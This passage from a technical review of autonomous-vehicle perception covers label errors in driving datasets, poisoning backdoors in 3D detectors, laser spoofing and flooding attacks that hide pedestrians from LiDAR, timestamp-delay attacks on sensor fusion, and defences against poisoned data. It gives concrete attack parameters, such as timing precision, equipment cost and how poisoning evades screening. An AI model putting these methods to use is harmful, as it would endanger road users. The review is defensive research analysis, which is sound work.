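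Much of this increase reflects KITTI's rules, which let annotators mark crowded or distant areas as "don't care" regions instead of labelling each object. The counts fall steeply when Penquitt and colleagues consider only larger objects on which the annotators largely agreed:

| Error in the original labels | All objects, agreement of at least 50% | At least 40 pixels high, agreement of at least 80% |
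|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Misplaced box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) |

The percentages are relative to the original number of boxes. The right-hand column is the better guide for nearby objects that a planner must avoid, and in that column misplaced boxes are more than twice as common as missing ones.

Other datasets have cruder faults. VentureBeat's *Popular autonomous vehicle data set contains critical flaws* reports that the founder of Roboflow, a computer vision company, found missing labels in about 5,000 of the 15,000 images in a Udacity driving dataset. Of these, 217 had no labels despite showing cars, pedestrians or street lights.

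### Boxes in the wrong place or of the wrong size

A LiDAR usually records only the two nearest sides of a car, which form an L shape in the point cloud, so the annotator has to estimate where the far sides are. Labelling rules cause further differences between boxes. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Waymo's engineers say that highly experienced annotators made the labels. But *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) gives two examples of faulty boxes in the Waymo Open dataset. A Toyota Prius has a box 0.4 m too wide because it includes the mirrors, and a pickup truck has a box 0.92 m too tall, apparently because of its antenna. The paper does not count how many other boxes have these faults.

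The best-documented fault in 3D labels comes from the time a LiDAR takes to turn. At ten turns a second, one scan takes 100 ms, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. The dataset gives all boxes in the scan the same timestamp, but the laser may have hit a given car up to 100 ms earlier or later. An annotator who fits the box tightly to the points therefore puts it where the car was when the laser hit it, rather than where it was at the timestamp.

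Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, measured how far annotated boxes were misplaced in ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset. Their software searched for a physically possible path for each vehicle that also matched the time at which each laser point was recorded. The original boxes were up to 2.5 m away from the corrected ones, mostly along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed but not with distance from the sensor.

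The Argoverse 2 boxes tended to be too far forward and those in the other two datasets too far back, as expected from the timing of their scans. The size of the problem in typical traffic is less certain, because the Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest in the dataset and the corrected positions are estimates.

### Misaligned camera and LiDAR recordings

Timing also causes errors when developers combine camera and LiDAR data, because a camera takes its picture almost instantly while the LiDAR is still turning. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by several vehicles, the average IoU between the sensors' views of an object was 0.37 when the developers paired images and scans by timestamp. It rose to 0.46 when they paired each object with the image closest in time to its laser points.

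The recorded position or direction of a sensor can also be wrong. If the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, an error of angle *δ* in its direction shifts a point near the image centre by *f* tan *δ* pixels at any distance, while a sideways error of *t* metres shifts a point *Z* metres away by *ft*/*Z* pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a 1° error shifts these points by 12 pixels, and a 5 cm error shifts a point 20 m away by less than 2. At 20 m, 12 pixels correspond to about 35 cm, so more than half of the laser points on a pedestrian 0.6 m wide could be matched with image features from the background.

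*Towards Consistent Object Detection via LiDAR-Camera Synergy* (2024) confirms that errors in angle reduce accuracy more than errors in position. Adding such errors during training made its detector more tolerant of them.

### Adding known amounts of error

Audits count errors but do not measure the harm those errors cause. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) tested this by corrupting the labels of KITTI camera images at known rates and retraining a 2D detector each time. The detector scored 0.629 with the original labels.

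| Error added | 25% rate | 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Extra boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| All three | 0.457 | 0.317 |

Missing and misplaced boxes did similar damage in this study, though this depends on how far the researchers moved the misplaced boxes. Their scores differed by at most 1.6 points. That difference may well be chance, because the score rose by 2.7 points when the rate of extra boxes doubled, which should not improve a detector.

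The drop in accuracy from missing boxes seems small for a dataset with half its labels gone, probably in part because of how researchers score detectors. If a random half of all cars have no box, the network's confidence in a typical car falls towards 0.5. Average precision depends on how detections rank by confidence, and the ranking hardly changes if confidence falls for all of them together. A self-driving car that ignores detections with confidence below 0.6 could still lose most of them, unless its engineers noticed and lowered the threshold.

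Most of the evidence on missing boxes in 3D detection comes from extreme cases. *SSC3OD* (2023) reports that a LiDAR detector's performance fell by more than 10% when most objects had no label, because the detector learned to treat the unlabeled objects as background.

Small misplacements appear to matter less. *FIND* (2026) tests a LiDAR detector that adapts to new data using its own predicted boxes. Shifting and resizing those boxes by up to 5% and rotating them by up to 5° lowered the detector's average precision by less than one point in two tests, and removing boxes did more harm. But 5% of a 4.5 m car is 22 cm, far less than the worst errors in Argoverse 2, and these boxes only selected regions of the scan for further processing. A fair comparison would require training the same 3D detector with equal shares of missing and misplaced boxes, with errors of the sizes found in audits.

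Wrong classes are rare in the audits but can lower a detector's accuracy. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) trained a detector on KITTI images with a tenth of the labels, after giving 20% of the objects random classes and using software to correct most of them. About 4% were still wrong, and the detector reached an mAP of 42.6%, compared with 47.2% on the original labels. Each error probably has a larger effect with so few labels than it would in a full dataset.

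### Why consistent errors do more harm

Suppose a network sees *n* similar cars whose labelled positions all have the same offset *b*, plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*. If training minimises the squared error, the network learns the average label, which differs from the true position by roughly

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the random error is 0.45 m, about the lengthwise spread in the Argoverse 2 sequences, the second term falls to 1.4 cm with 1,000 cars. The offset *b* stays the same however many cars the developer adds. If the validation labels have the same offset, the detector scores better by reproducing it.

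Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors to the Argoverse 2 validation labels, which lowered the measured average precision of an existing detector from 30.5 to 26.0. Because they did not retrain a detector on the bad labels, the test shows how sensitive a benchmark is to such errors but gives little evidence about what a detector learns from them.

Missing boxes do not average out in the same way. Random gaps only make the detector less confident, but if the same kinds of objects are consistently left unlabeled, it learns to ignore them. Penquitt and colleagues found signs of this learning on KITTI. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average recall of 82% on those labels but 37% on a more complete set. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not trained on the original labels, rose from 51% to 62%. Many of the added objects were therefore visible enough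 for a detector to find, and RT-DETR-L had probably learned to ignore them because the original labels left them out. Differences in how the two groups of annotators drew boxes may explain part of its drop.

*Are Dense Labels Always Necessary for 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud?* (2024) points the same way. Its researchers labelled one object per scan, so the number of labels was the same each time. An ordinary detector did much worse when they always chose a distant or cut-off object, which left every easy one unlabelled. (Distant objects also have fewer points to learn from, so the pattern of gaps may not be the only cause.)

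A backdoor is a consistent error of this kind that applies only under a rare condition. An annotator who never labels half-hidden motorcycles and an attacker who deletes the box of every car with a certain object on its roof both train the detector to treat objects with a particular visible feature as background. A carefully labelled test set can reveal the annotator's omission because it affects ordinary traffic, but it would not reveal the backdoor because ordinary test sets don't contain the attacker's trigger.

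### When a detector labels its own training data

Developers can label new scans automatically by keeping a detector's boxes that are above some confidence threshold, then train the next detector on them. The new labels can include nearly all objects of a kind that annotators often missed, or leave them out entirely. Suppose annotators labelled 40% of half-hidden motorcycles and the detector cannot tell the labelled ones from the rest. Under the plain logarithmic loss, it gives all of them a confidence of about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the next training set has no labels for half-hidden motorcycles. If the annotators had labelled 70% of them, the next set would have labels for nearly all of them.

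Experiments have found that training on automatic labels can correct some errors and reinforce others. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (2022) describes a detector that started from rough automatic labels of moving objects and learned to find parked cars those labels had missed, because parked cars have the same shape as moving ones. In *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units* (2024), recall also rose from round to round, but some false detections had such high confidence that they passed the filter every time. The detector's confidence in them grew until the researchers added human labels.

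These experiments do not measure how many misses one detector passes on to the next. RT-DETR-L's low recall on KITTI suggests the risk, since a team that used it to label new images would probably leave the same kinds of objects unlabeled. Human checkers may not notice these omissions, because a missing box, unlike a wrong one, leaves nothing on the screen to correct.

A backdoored detector could spread its fault in the same way, but only if cars with the trigger appear in the new scans. It will leave those cars unlabelled, and its successor will learn from a poisoned dataset that no attacker has touched.

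### Finding planted errors among accidental ones

An attacker who deletes one box in each of 37 frames alters 1% of the usual 3,712 KITTI training frames. By the stricter count of Penquitt and colleagues, a set of that size already has about 480 missing boxes, so the attacker's deletions would make up only 7% of the missing boxes found by even a perfect search. By the broader count, they would make up about 0.3%.

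Error-finding software misses many real label errors. When the team tested several methods on KITTI's real errors, the best one ranked apparent false alarms by confidence. It found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its proposals were correct. Loss inspection, which *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* had tested on simulated label errors, found 25%. Reviewing every apparent false alarm would catch nearly all the errors, but people would have to check about 56 boxes for each error found. The quality of a ranking also depends on the detector. The method of Riedlinger and colleagues was far better than ranking by confidence with CenterPoint on nuScenes, but no better with PointPillars.

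Routine label checks can remove some poison by accident, because a developer can restore a deleted bounding box without knowing who deleted it. The checks need a detector trained on other, trusted data, since one trained on the poisoned set may have learned to ignore the cars whose labels are missing. Kang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their internal detector, trained on audited labels, gave better results than the public one trained on Lyft's noisy labels.

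A single labelling error is weak evidence of an attack. Even a missing box on a close, fully visible car can be accidental, and the Lyft audit found such cases within 20 m. A group of errors would be stronger evidence if they shared a feature that does not make labelling harder, such as the same object on every unlabelled car. A label audit cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct.

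## Experiments that corrupt sensor data while the car is driving

An unpoisoned detector can still miss an obstacle if its input data is wrong. Researchers have corrupted this data by aiming lasers at a car's LiDAR and by delaying one sensor's messages inside the car. In a few of these tests, the car's planner and brakes could respond to the detections, unlike in the road tests with poisoned detectors.

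### How false laser pulses change a point cloud

If the reflection of a LiDAR pulse returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance of

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A simple LiDAR cannot distinguish its own reflection from a stronger pulse of the same wavelength that someone else has sent. The false pulse arrives at a different time, so it moves the point closer or farther along the same line of sight. With enough of these points, an attacker can draw an object that isn't there.

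To draw a particular shape, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire, because a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m. Hiding a real object takes less precision. The attacker floods the LiDAR with false pulses that drown out almost every real reflection. The points on a car or pedestrian then land at random distances, so the detector receives only noise from them.

Light is not the only way in. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, investigate how electromagnetic interference can change a LiDAR's output.

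### What newer LiDARs resist

Most early spoofing studies used a single LiDAR model from 2016, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, extended the research to nine models. Many of the newer ones vary the time between pulses at random. One, the Hesai XT32, instead uses pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs and apparently accepting a reflection only if the gap between the two pulses is right. Manufacturers added both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, not to withstand deliberate attacks.

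The table shows how the team's equipment could affect five of the models at short range. The last column covers only points within the angle the attack reached.

| LiDAR (year) | Protection | False points added | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 78% |
| VLP-32c (2017) | None | 9,711 | 72% |
| Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | 80% |
| Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 25% |
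| XT32 (2020) | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2% |

The VLP-16 was the only model on which the team could control the shape of the false object. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. On the newer models, random laser timing scattered the false points, which prevents an attacker from producing the shape of a convincing car but does little against flooding. The low figure for the Helios is misleading because its field of view is unusually tall. In the central part, where traffic appears, the attack worked about as well as on other models.

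Sato and colleagues then simulated a false car up to 14 m ahead in KITTI scans. With the VLP-16's regular timing, five detectors trained on KITTI reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The test counted any overlap between a reported box and the false car as a success, which favored the attacker. But the position errors the team used to simulate random timing are about twice what their formula gives for the firing intervals they measured, so the simulation may exaggerate how much random timing helps.

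The attack's success also depended heavily on the training data, even though nobody had tampered with it. Against random timing, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on a PointPillars detector trained on nuScenes, 30% on one trained on KITTI and 16% on one trained on Waymo's data. The nuScenes detector could report a vehicle from as few as ten points, perhaps because it learned from the sparse scans of a LiDAR with only 32 beams. A detector that can recognise a car from very few points is easier to fool with a false car, but it is also harder to stop it from detecting a real one.

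Fingerprinting protects better against attacks that remove real points than against attacks that add false ones. About 100 false points got past the XT32's check, which was enough for most detectors to report a car that wasn't there, so fingerprinting lowered the success of these attacks by only 3% on average. Removing 100 real points seldom hides a car, so fingerprinting lowered the success of removal attacks by 63%.

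A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more pulses and so more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that varies the strength of the pulses as well as their timing. The chip protected 73% of the point cloud under attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead presents a method for recovering the real points from the full signal that reaches the sensor.

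### Attacks on moving cars

Before 2025, researchers had tested laser attacks only on stationary LiDARs or at speeds of up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built roadside equipment that automatically tracks an approaching LiDAR. They placed it about 10 m from a pedestrian on a private road and drove a car towards the pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. They started the attack when the car was up to 110 m away.

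They also developed a stronger attack for LiDARs with fingerprinting. It concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the target, which makes two pulses more likely to match the expected gap. When the LiDAR was stationary, this attack removed at least 96% of the points in a limited area on both the XT32 and the AT128, another model with fingerprinting.

The table compares the results at 60 km/h with those from drives without an attack. The Horizon faced the ordinary flooding attack, and the AT128 faced the stronger one. Each figure is the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

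| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works on a fast-moving car. When the pedestrian was 10 to 40 m away, the detector found them in every scan without the attack and missed them in nearly every scan with it. Driving faster did not weaken the attack.

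The AT128 results are much less convincing at close range. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. Below 10 m, it missed the pedestrian more often without the attack. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 m, but its success rate at shorter distances includes many scans in which the detector would have failed anyway. Run-time attack experiments therefore need a control, as poisoning studies do.

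Whether the car could still stop depends on where it first detects the pedestrian. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a time *τ* to react and brakes at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h but only 9 m from 30 km/h. An attack that works until the car is 20 m from a pedestrian could make a collision unavoidable at 60 km/h. At 30 km/h, the Horizon's detector found the pedestrian in 22% of scans between 10 and 20 m. At ten scans a second, that would be two or three detections, possibly enough for the car to brake in time.

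Sato and colleagues made only four runs at each speed, with one pedestrian on one road, so the percentages are less certain than one might expect from the number of scans. Their equipment also relies on a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height.

In these fast drives, the detections did not control the car. In separate closed-loop tests, the team let Autoware, an open-source driving software, brake a small vehicle fitted with a VLP-32c LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued.

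These tests show that false LiDAR data can cause a real vehicle to crash or stop. However, the VLP-32c LiDAR sensor has neither of the newer protections, and the software found objects by grouping nearby points instead of using a neural network. A modern robotaxi with several kinds of sensors might respond differently.

Not every false detection causes dangerous braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and concluded that it is still difficult to create a false object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR. They consider a false moving object at medium range more practical. If the object persists over several scans, the car's software may predict that the object will cross the car's path, and brake hard.

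### Delaying one sensor's data

An attacker can also mislead a car with real but old sensor data. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) call this attack DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, which an attacker might get through a maintenance port, a software flaw or a tampered part.

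Cameras and LiDARs record at slightly different moments, so the fusion software uses timestamps to match each image with a scan. An attacker inside the network could disrupt the clocks, falsify timestamps or impersonate a sensor and resend old data as new. The time at which the software combines the data is then

$$t_{\text{combined}} = t_{\text{captured}} + \delta_{\text{clock}} + \delta_{\text{network}} + \delta_{\text{attack}}$$

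The clock error and network delay are normally close to zero. The attacker adds the last term, and the false timestamp prevents the software from correcting for it.

The team tested the effect on two fused detectors, MVX-Net with KITTI data and BEVFusion with nuScenes data. They used ready-trained detectors and delayed only the test data. The table gives the mAP for cars:

| Delayed data | MVX-Net | BEVFusion |
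|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| LiDAR, five frames | 1.0 | 30.5 |

Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut MVX-Net's mAP by 88.5%, while delaying the camera had almost no effect, because MVX-Net places its boxes mainly according to the LiDAR data. Poisoning the camera data can still be harmful, since BadFusion trained the same type of detector to follow a trigger in the image.

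The fall in mAP comes mostly from using old data, not from misalignment between the sensors. When both sensors are one frame late, their data matches again, yet MVX-Net's mAP stays at 9.7 and BEVFusion's falls even further. BEVFusion does better when only the LiDAR is late, presumably because the current image corrects some of the error.

Despite an mAP of 9.7, the detector may have found most cars but put them where they were a moment earlier. One frame in KITTI lasts about 0.1 seconds, so if a car is moving at 8 m/s (29 km/h) relative to the self-driving car, a one-frame delay puts its box 0.8 m out of place, just enough to count as a miss under KITTI's 70% overlap rule. Shahriar and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the boxes with the labels from the older scan. A misplaced box can still be dangerous, because an oncoming car approaching at 30 m/s would appear 3 m farther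 away than it is.

BEVFusion's mAP for cars was the same with a LiDAR delay of one frame as with five, although older scans should show moving cars farther from their current positions. The longer delays may not have reached the detector as intended.

### Delays and object tracking

Driving software also has to follow each object from frame to frame. The usual score for this is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

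$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}}$$

An identity switch occurs when the software mistakes one tracked object for another. Shahriar and colleagues tested a tracker called MMF-JDT on cars in KITTI. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced MOTA by 73%, from 82.1 to 22.1, and raised the number of identity switches from 10 to 78. Delaying only the LiDAR had little effect, the reverse of what they found for detection. They suggest that the tracker relies more on the camera because colour and texture help it recognise the same car again.

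When both sensors were delayed by five frames, MOTA was still 80.9. Random delays of up to five frames in both sensors reduced it to 32.4, because the images and scans no longer matched or arrived in a regular order. The high score for equal delays is misleading as a measure of safety. Five KITTI frames last half a second, so the car's planner would be using object positions that are half a second old, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

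### The hardware test and the simulated crashes

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether false timestamps could fool real networking equipment by connecting three small computers through an automotive network. Two replayed KITTI images and LiDAR scans, and the third matched them. When they changed the timestamps on 11 LiDAR messages, the matching software paired scans with the wrong images, which confirms that it accepts the timestamps it receives as correct. But the test ran at one frame a second instead of KITTI's ten, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could do this at the normal frame rate.

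The team then ran Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo, where the planner and brakes responded to the detections. They impersonated the car's three LiDARs and sent old scans with new timestamps. In one case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and crashed into it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the software that tracks the car's position, and the car drifted into a kerb.

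The simulations show how a delay could lead to a crash, but the paper gives no number of trials or crash rate. The only camera listed for the simulated car was for traffic lights, so these crashes are weak evidence about whether current camera images could have compensated for the old LiDAR data. Shahriar and colleagues have not tested the attack on a physical car. They acknowledge that an attacker would have to study the car's network first, and that ordinary variations in network delay might make the attack harder to control.

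Possible protections include signed timestamps and message counters that expose repeated data. If the software detects a delay but cannot correct it, the car can slow down and leave more space.

### Similar faults without an attacker

An overloaded computer or network can also delay sensor data. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research in which small accidental delays in one sensor considerably degraded perception. If the software knows about a constant delay, it can compensate for it more easily than for a random one.

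Weather affects a LiDAR differently from a targeted laser attack. Fog scatters light on the way to an object and on the way back. If it removes a fraction *α* of the light per metre, the strength of the reflection falls by a factor of

$$e^{-2\alpha d}$$

compared with clear air. With an *α* of 0.02 per metre, 45% of the signal would remain for an object 20 m away but only 4% for one 80 m away. The car therefore loses distant objects first and can respond by slowing down. The flooding attack can hide one pedestrian at 30 m while the rest of the scan looks normal. Rain, fog and snow can also add false points near the sensor, but they do not arrange them in the shape of a car.

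The downsampling tests by Sato and colleagues give a rough idea of how lost LiDAR points, for example from faulty beams, affect detection. They thinned the points on a nearby vehicle to imitate fingerprinting. With 100 points left, detectors found the vehicle almost as often as before. With ten left, the result depended heavily on the detector and its training data. A few failed beams should therefore matter little for nearby cars and much more for distant pedestrians, which return few points. The tests removed random points, but real beam failures remove whole rows, so their effect could be larger.

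A misaligned sensor causes a more persistent problem, because it affects every drive until someone recalibrates it.

### Comparison with poisoning

| | Laser attack | Delayed sensor data | Backdoor from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Laser equipment and a way to aim it | Access to the car's internal network | A way to alter training data, and a trigger on the road |
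| Timing | While the car approaches | While the attacker has access to the network | Before or during training, then again on the road |
| Distance from the car | In view of the LiDAR, up to 110 m in tests | Anywhere, if remote access works | Trigger in view of the sensors |
| Cars at risk | One at a time in tests | One, or more with the same software flaw | Every car with the poisoned release that meets the trigger |
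| Repair | Better LiDARs, or software that detects the attack | Secure the network and timestamps | Find the poisoned data, retrain and update the cars |

A determined attacker could afford the equipment for the laser attacks. Sato and colleagues spent about $2,300 on parts, plus about $11,400 on laboratory instruments and a laptop. Poisoning may cost less, but the attacker has to get the altered data into the right training set and wait for the developer to release the detector. A laser attacker can see immediately whether the car reacts and try again.

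A network attack could affect almost as many cars as poisoning if a remotely exploitable flaw or a tampered part affects many cars. Each roadside laser device in the tests tracked only one LiDAR at a time.

When vehicles share sensor data, an attacker can also send the kind of harmful data described in *MADE* to several nearby vehicles at once, without lasers or access to their internal networks. The attacker must take part in the sharing and be within communication range. The effect should end when the other vehicles stop using the data, unlike the effect of BadMDA.

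A run-time weakness may take longer to fix than a backdoor, even though each attack lasts only seconds. Once a developer finds the poisoned data, they can retrain the model and repair every car with a software update. Fixing a LiDAR with predictable timing might require new hardware, and replacing sensors across a fleet is slow and expensive. Until then, software could look for the unusual noise that flooding creates and slow the car down when it detects it. But poisoned data can be very difficult to find, whereas a car that suddenly brakes or crashes gives the developer an incident to investigate.

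### Could corrupted recordings become training data?

Developers like to add unusual scenes to their training data, such as drives with sudden braking or a missed pedestrian. Sensor data corrupted by a run-time attack could therefore end up in a training dataset even if the attacker did not intend to poison it.

The effect would depend on how the developer labels the recording. A human annotator who sees a pedestrian in the camera image might draw a box around the noisy LiDAR points, which could even make the next detector more robust. An automatic labeller that relies on LiDAR might leave the pedestrian out. Training would then teach the next detector to treat similar noise as background, much as a deleted label would.

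One attack would probably have little influence on the new detector. If it lasts ten seconds and the developer labels two frames a second, it produces 20 labelled frames. That is 0.05% of a dataset with 40,000 labelled frames, a tenth of the poisoning rate in the main Mirage experiment. The new detector might also learn to miss people only in scans full of noise, where the old one already fails. Repeated attacks or a labelling process that fails the same way each time would be a greater concern.

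The laser and delay experiments do not show how corrupted data affects training, because they tested existing detectors and did not retrain any on that data. There is better evidence that accidental errors reach training data, such as the misplaced boxes Justo Miro and colleagues found in Argoverse 2. A timing fault in a fleet's recording cars could also skew thousands of frames in the same direction, so it may be a more likely source of bad training data than a brief laser attack.

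## Tests of defences against poisoned data

A developer can look for poisoned data before training, weaken its effect during training, or look for a backdoor in the finished detector. Researchers have proposed methods for each stage, nearly all for classifiers, which give one answer per image or object. Tests on 3D detectors are rare. Zhang and colleagues tried one defence against their roof-object attack. BadFusion tested three general-purpose defences, which had almost no effect.

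### Records of where data came from

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, list trusted records of where data came from as one protection against poisoning. These records can include a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Moving a single point in a scan changes the hash, so a developer who saved the hash when the scan was recorded can tell whether anyone has edited the file since.

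Checking stored scans against their hashes would expose a cloud employee who alters them. It would not expose a contributor who edits scans before uploading them, or someone who leaves an object in the street, because the poison is already in the file when the developer calculates the hash. In their experiment, Tsai and colleagues instead had a small test vehicle use hashes to check its software and model files for changes. A backdoored detector would pass that check because the backdoor was already there when the developer approved the model.

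Records of who supplied each scan also help after an attack, because a developer who finds one poisoned scan can remove everything from the same contributor and retrain. Developers could also limit how much data any one contributor supplies. Zhang and colleagues' attack was much weaker at low poisoning rates, so a limit of 1% would force that attacker to pose as several contributors to reach a higher rate.

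### Reviewing labels and scans

If a share *π* of the frames is poisoned and reviewers check *m* frames at random, the chance that they see at least one poisoned frame is

$$1-(1-\pi)^m$$

If 0.5% of frames are poisoned, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned frame. Recognising the poison is harder, because the sample would contain about three poisoned frames and, if the dataset is like KITTI, about 77 accidentally missing boxes by the stricter of the two counts in the 2026 audit. Reviewers would probably take a deliberately deleted box for another labelling mistake and correct it without suspecting an attack.

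Shrunken boxes should be easier to notice. A car's box with a quarter of the normal volume, as in BadFusion, would stand out in a list sorted by size. The attacker could shrink the boxes less, but the detector's errors would then be smaller too.

In clean-label poisoning the labels are correct, so reviewers would have to find the fault in the scan. Points directly behind a dense cluster suggest that someone edited the file, and Mirage's software left such points in place. Checking for them is simple in principle, but it would miss poisoning that uses real objects in the street or careful simulations like Zhang and colleagues' ray casting.

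### Screening for outliers

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for detecting poisoned samples from the features a trained network computes. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it, and records the features it computes just before its final output. A classifier that has learned a backdoor recognises triggered samples by the trigger and other samples in the class by their shape, so the two groups tend to have different features.

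Activation clustering takes all samples with the same label and splits them into two groups by similarity. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious. Spectral signatures, which *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds through Additional Point* (2024) lists among the defences for point-cloud classifiers, instead finds the direction in which the samples of a class vary most. Each sample then gets a score

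$$s_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where *h*ᵢ is the sample's features, *h̄* is the class average and *v* is that direction. The developer removes the samples with the highest scores and trains again.

Both methods have more trouble when poison is rare. Suppose a share *ε* of a class has the trigger, and the trigger shifts the features by a distance Δ. The shift adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ² to the variance in that direction. To match an ordinary variance of *σ*², it has to be

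$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

which is 3.3*σ* at a rate of 10% and 14*σ* at 0.5%.

Both methods also require one label and one set of features per sample, but a labelled nuScenes frame has 35 boxes on average. If the developer averages the features over all the boxes in a frame, one triggered car shifts the average by only Δ/35. Averaging also reduces the ordinary variation, but only by a factor of √35, so the trigger stands out about six times less. Parsons and Li expect this kind of dilution to protect Mirage.

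The developer could screen each box separately. That might work against clean-label poisoning or shrunken boxes, but it fails against the crudest attack, which is deleting a car's box. The car then has no label, so it isn't in any class that the developer would screen. Parsons and Li consider it unresolved what should count as one sample in a detector. There appear to be no published results for either method on 3D detectors.

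### How many flagged frames are poisoned

Suppose a developer has 100,000 frames, 500 of them poisoned, and a screen that catches 90% of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (These rates are invented, and probably generous for a driving dataset.) The screen flags 450 poisoned frames and 4,975 clean ones, 5,425 in total. The share of flagged frames that are poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.005\times 0.9}{0.005\times 0.9+0.995\times 0.05}\approx 8\%$$

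where *r* is the share of poisoned frames caught and *f* is the false positive rate. At 35 boxes a frame, reviewers would have to check about 190,000 boxes.

The developer could skip the review and delete every flagged frame. This would remove 5% of the clean data and leave 50 poisoned frames, a poisoning rate of about 0.05%, far below the lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues report a successful attack. But outlier screens tend to flag unusual scenes, which dataset teams deliberately collect. A detector trained without these scenes might do worse on the rare hazards for which the developer most needs data.

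If a second screen with the same error rates checked the flagged frames, it would flag 405 poisoned frames and about 249 clean ones, so 62% of the frames flagged by both screens would be poisoned. This assumes that the two screens' errors are unrelated. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the same features, so combining them would probably help much less.

### Adding harmless objects during training

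Zhang and colleagues tested whether a developer could teach the detector that a car with something on its roof is still a car. They added as many new scans as there were poisoned ones. Every vehicle in the new scans kept its label and had a sphere, cylinder or box of random size and position on its roof. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%, or to 72% when all the added objects were box-shaped, like the attacker's.

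If the network couldn't tell the harmless objects from the attacker's, training with the plain logarithmic loss would lead it to give vehicles carrying either kind a confidence equal to the share of them that kept their labels. In the main attack, two-thirds of the vehicles in the poisoned scans had the attacker's object, while every vehicle in the added scans had a harmless one. If the same proportions held here, there were about three harmless box-shaped objects for every two poisoned ones, which would give a confidence of 0.6. That would be above many detection thresholds, yet the detector still missed 72% of the vehicles. It had apparently learned to tell the attacker's object from the others, perhaps by its exact size and position.

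This defence could probably do better than the test shows, because a developer can easily simulate thousands of extra scans, and Zhang and colleagues give results only for equal numbers. They give no figures for the effect on ordinary cars. They also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, although they point out that it depends on guessing the trigger's shape, size and position.

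Even so, this is the most promising result on a 3D detector so far, and the added scans are useful even without an attack, because real cars carry luggage. Routine augmentation has done less well, as it did not stop the MOBA backdoor of Chaturvedi and colleagues.

### Augmentation that spreads the poison

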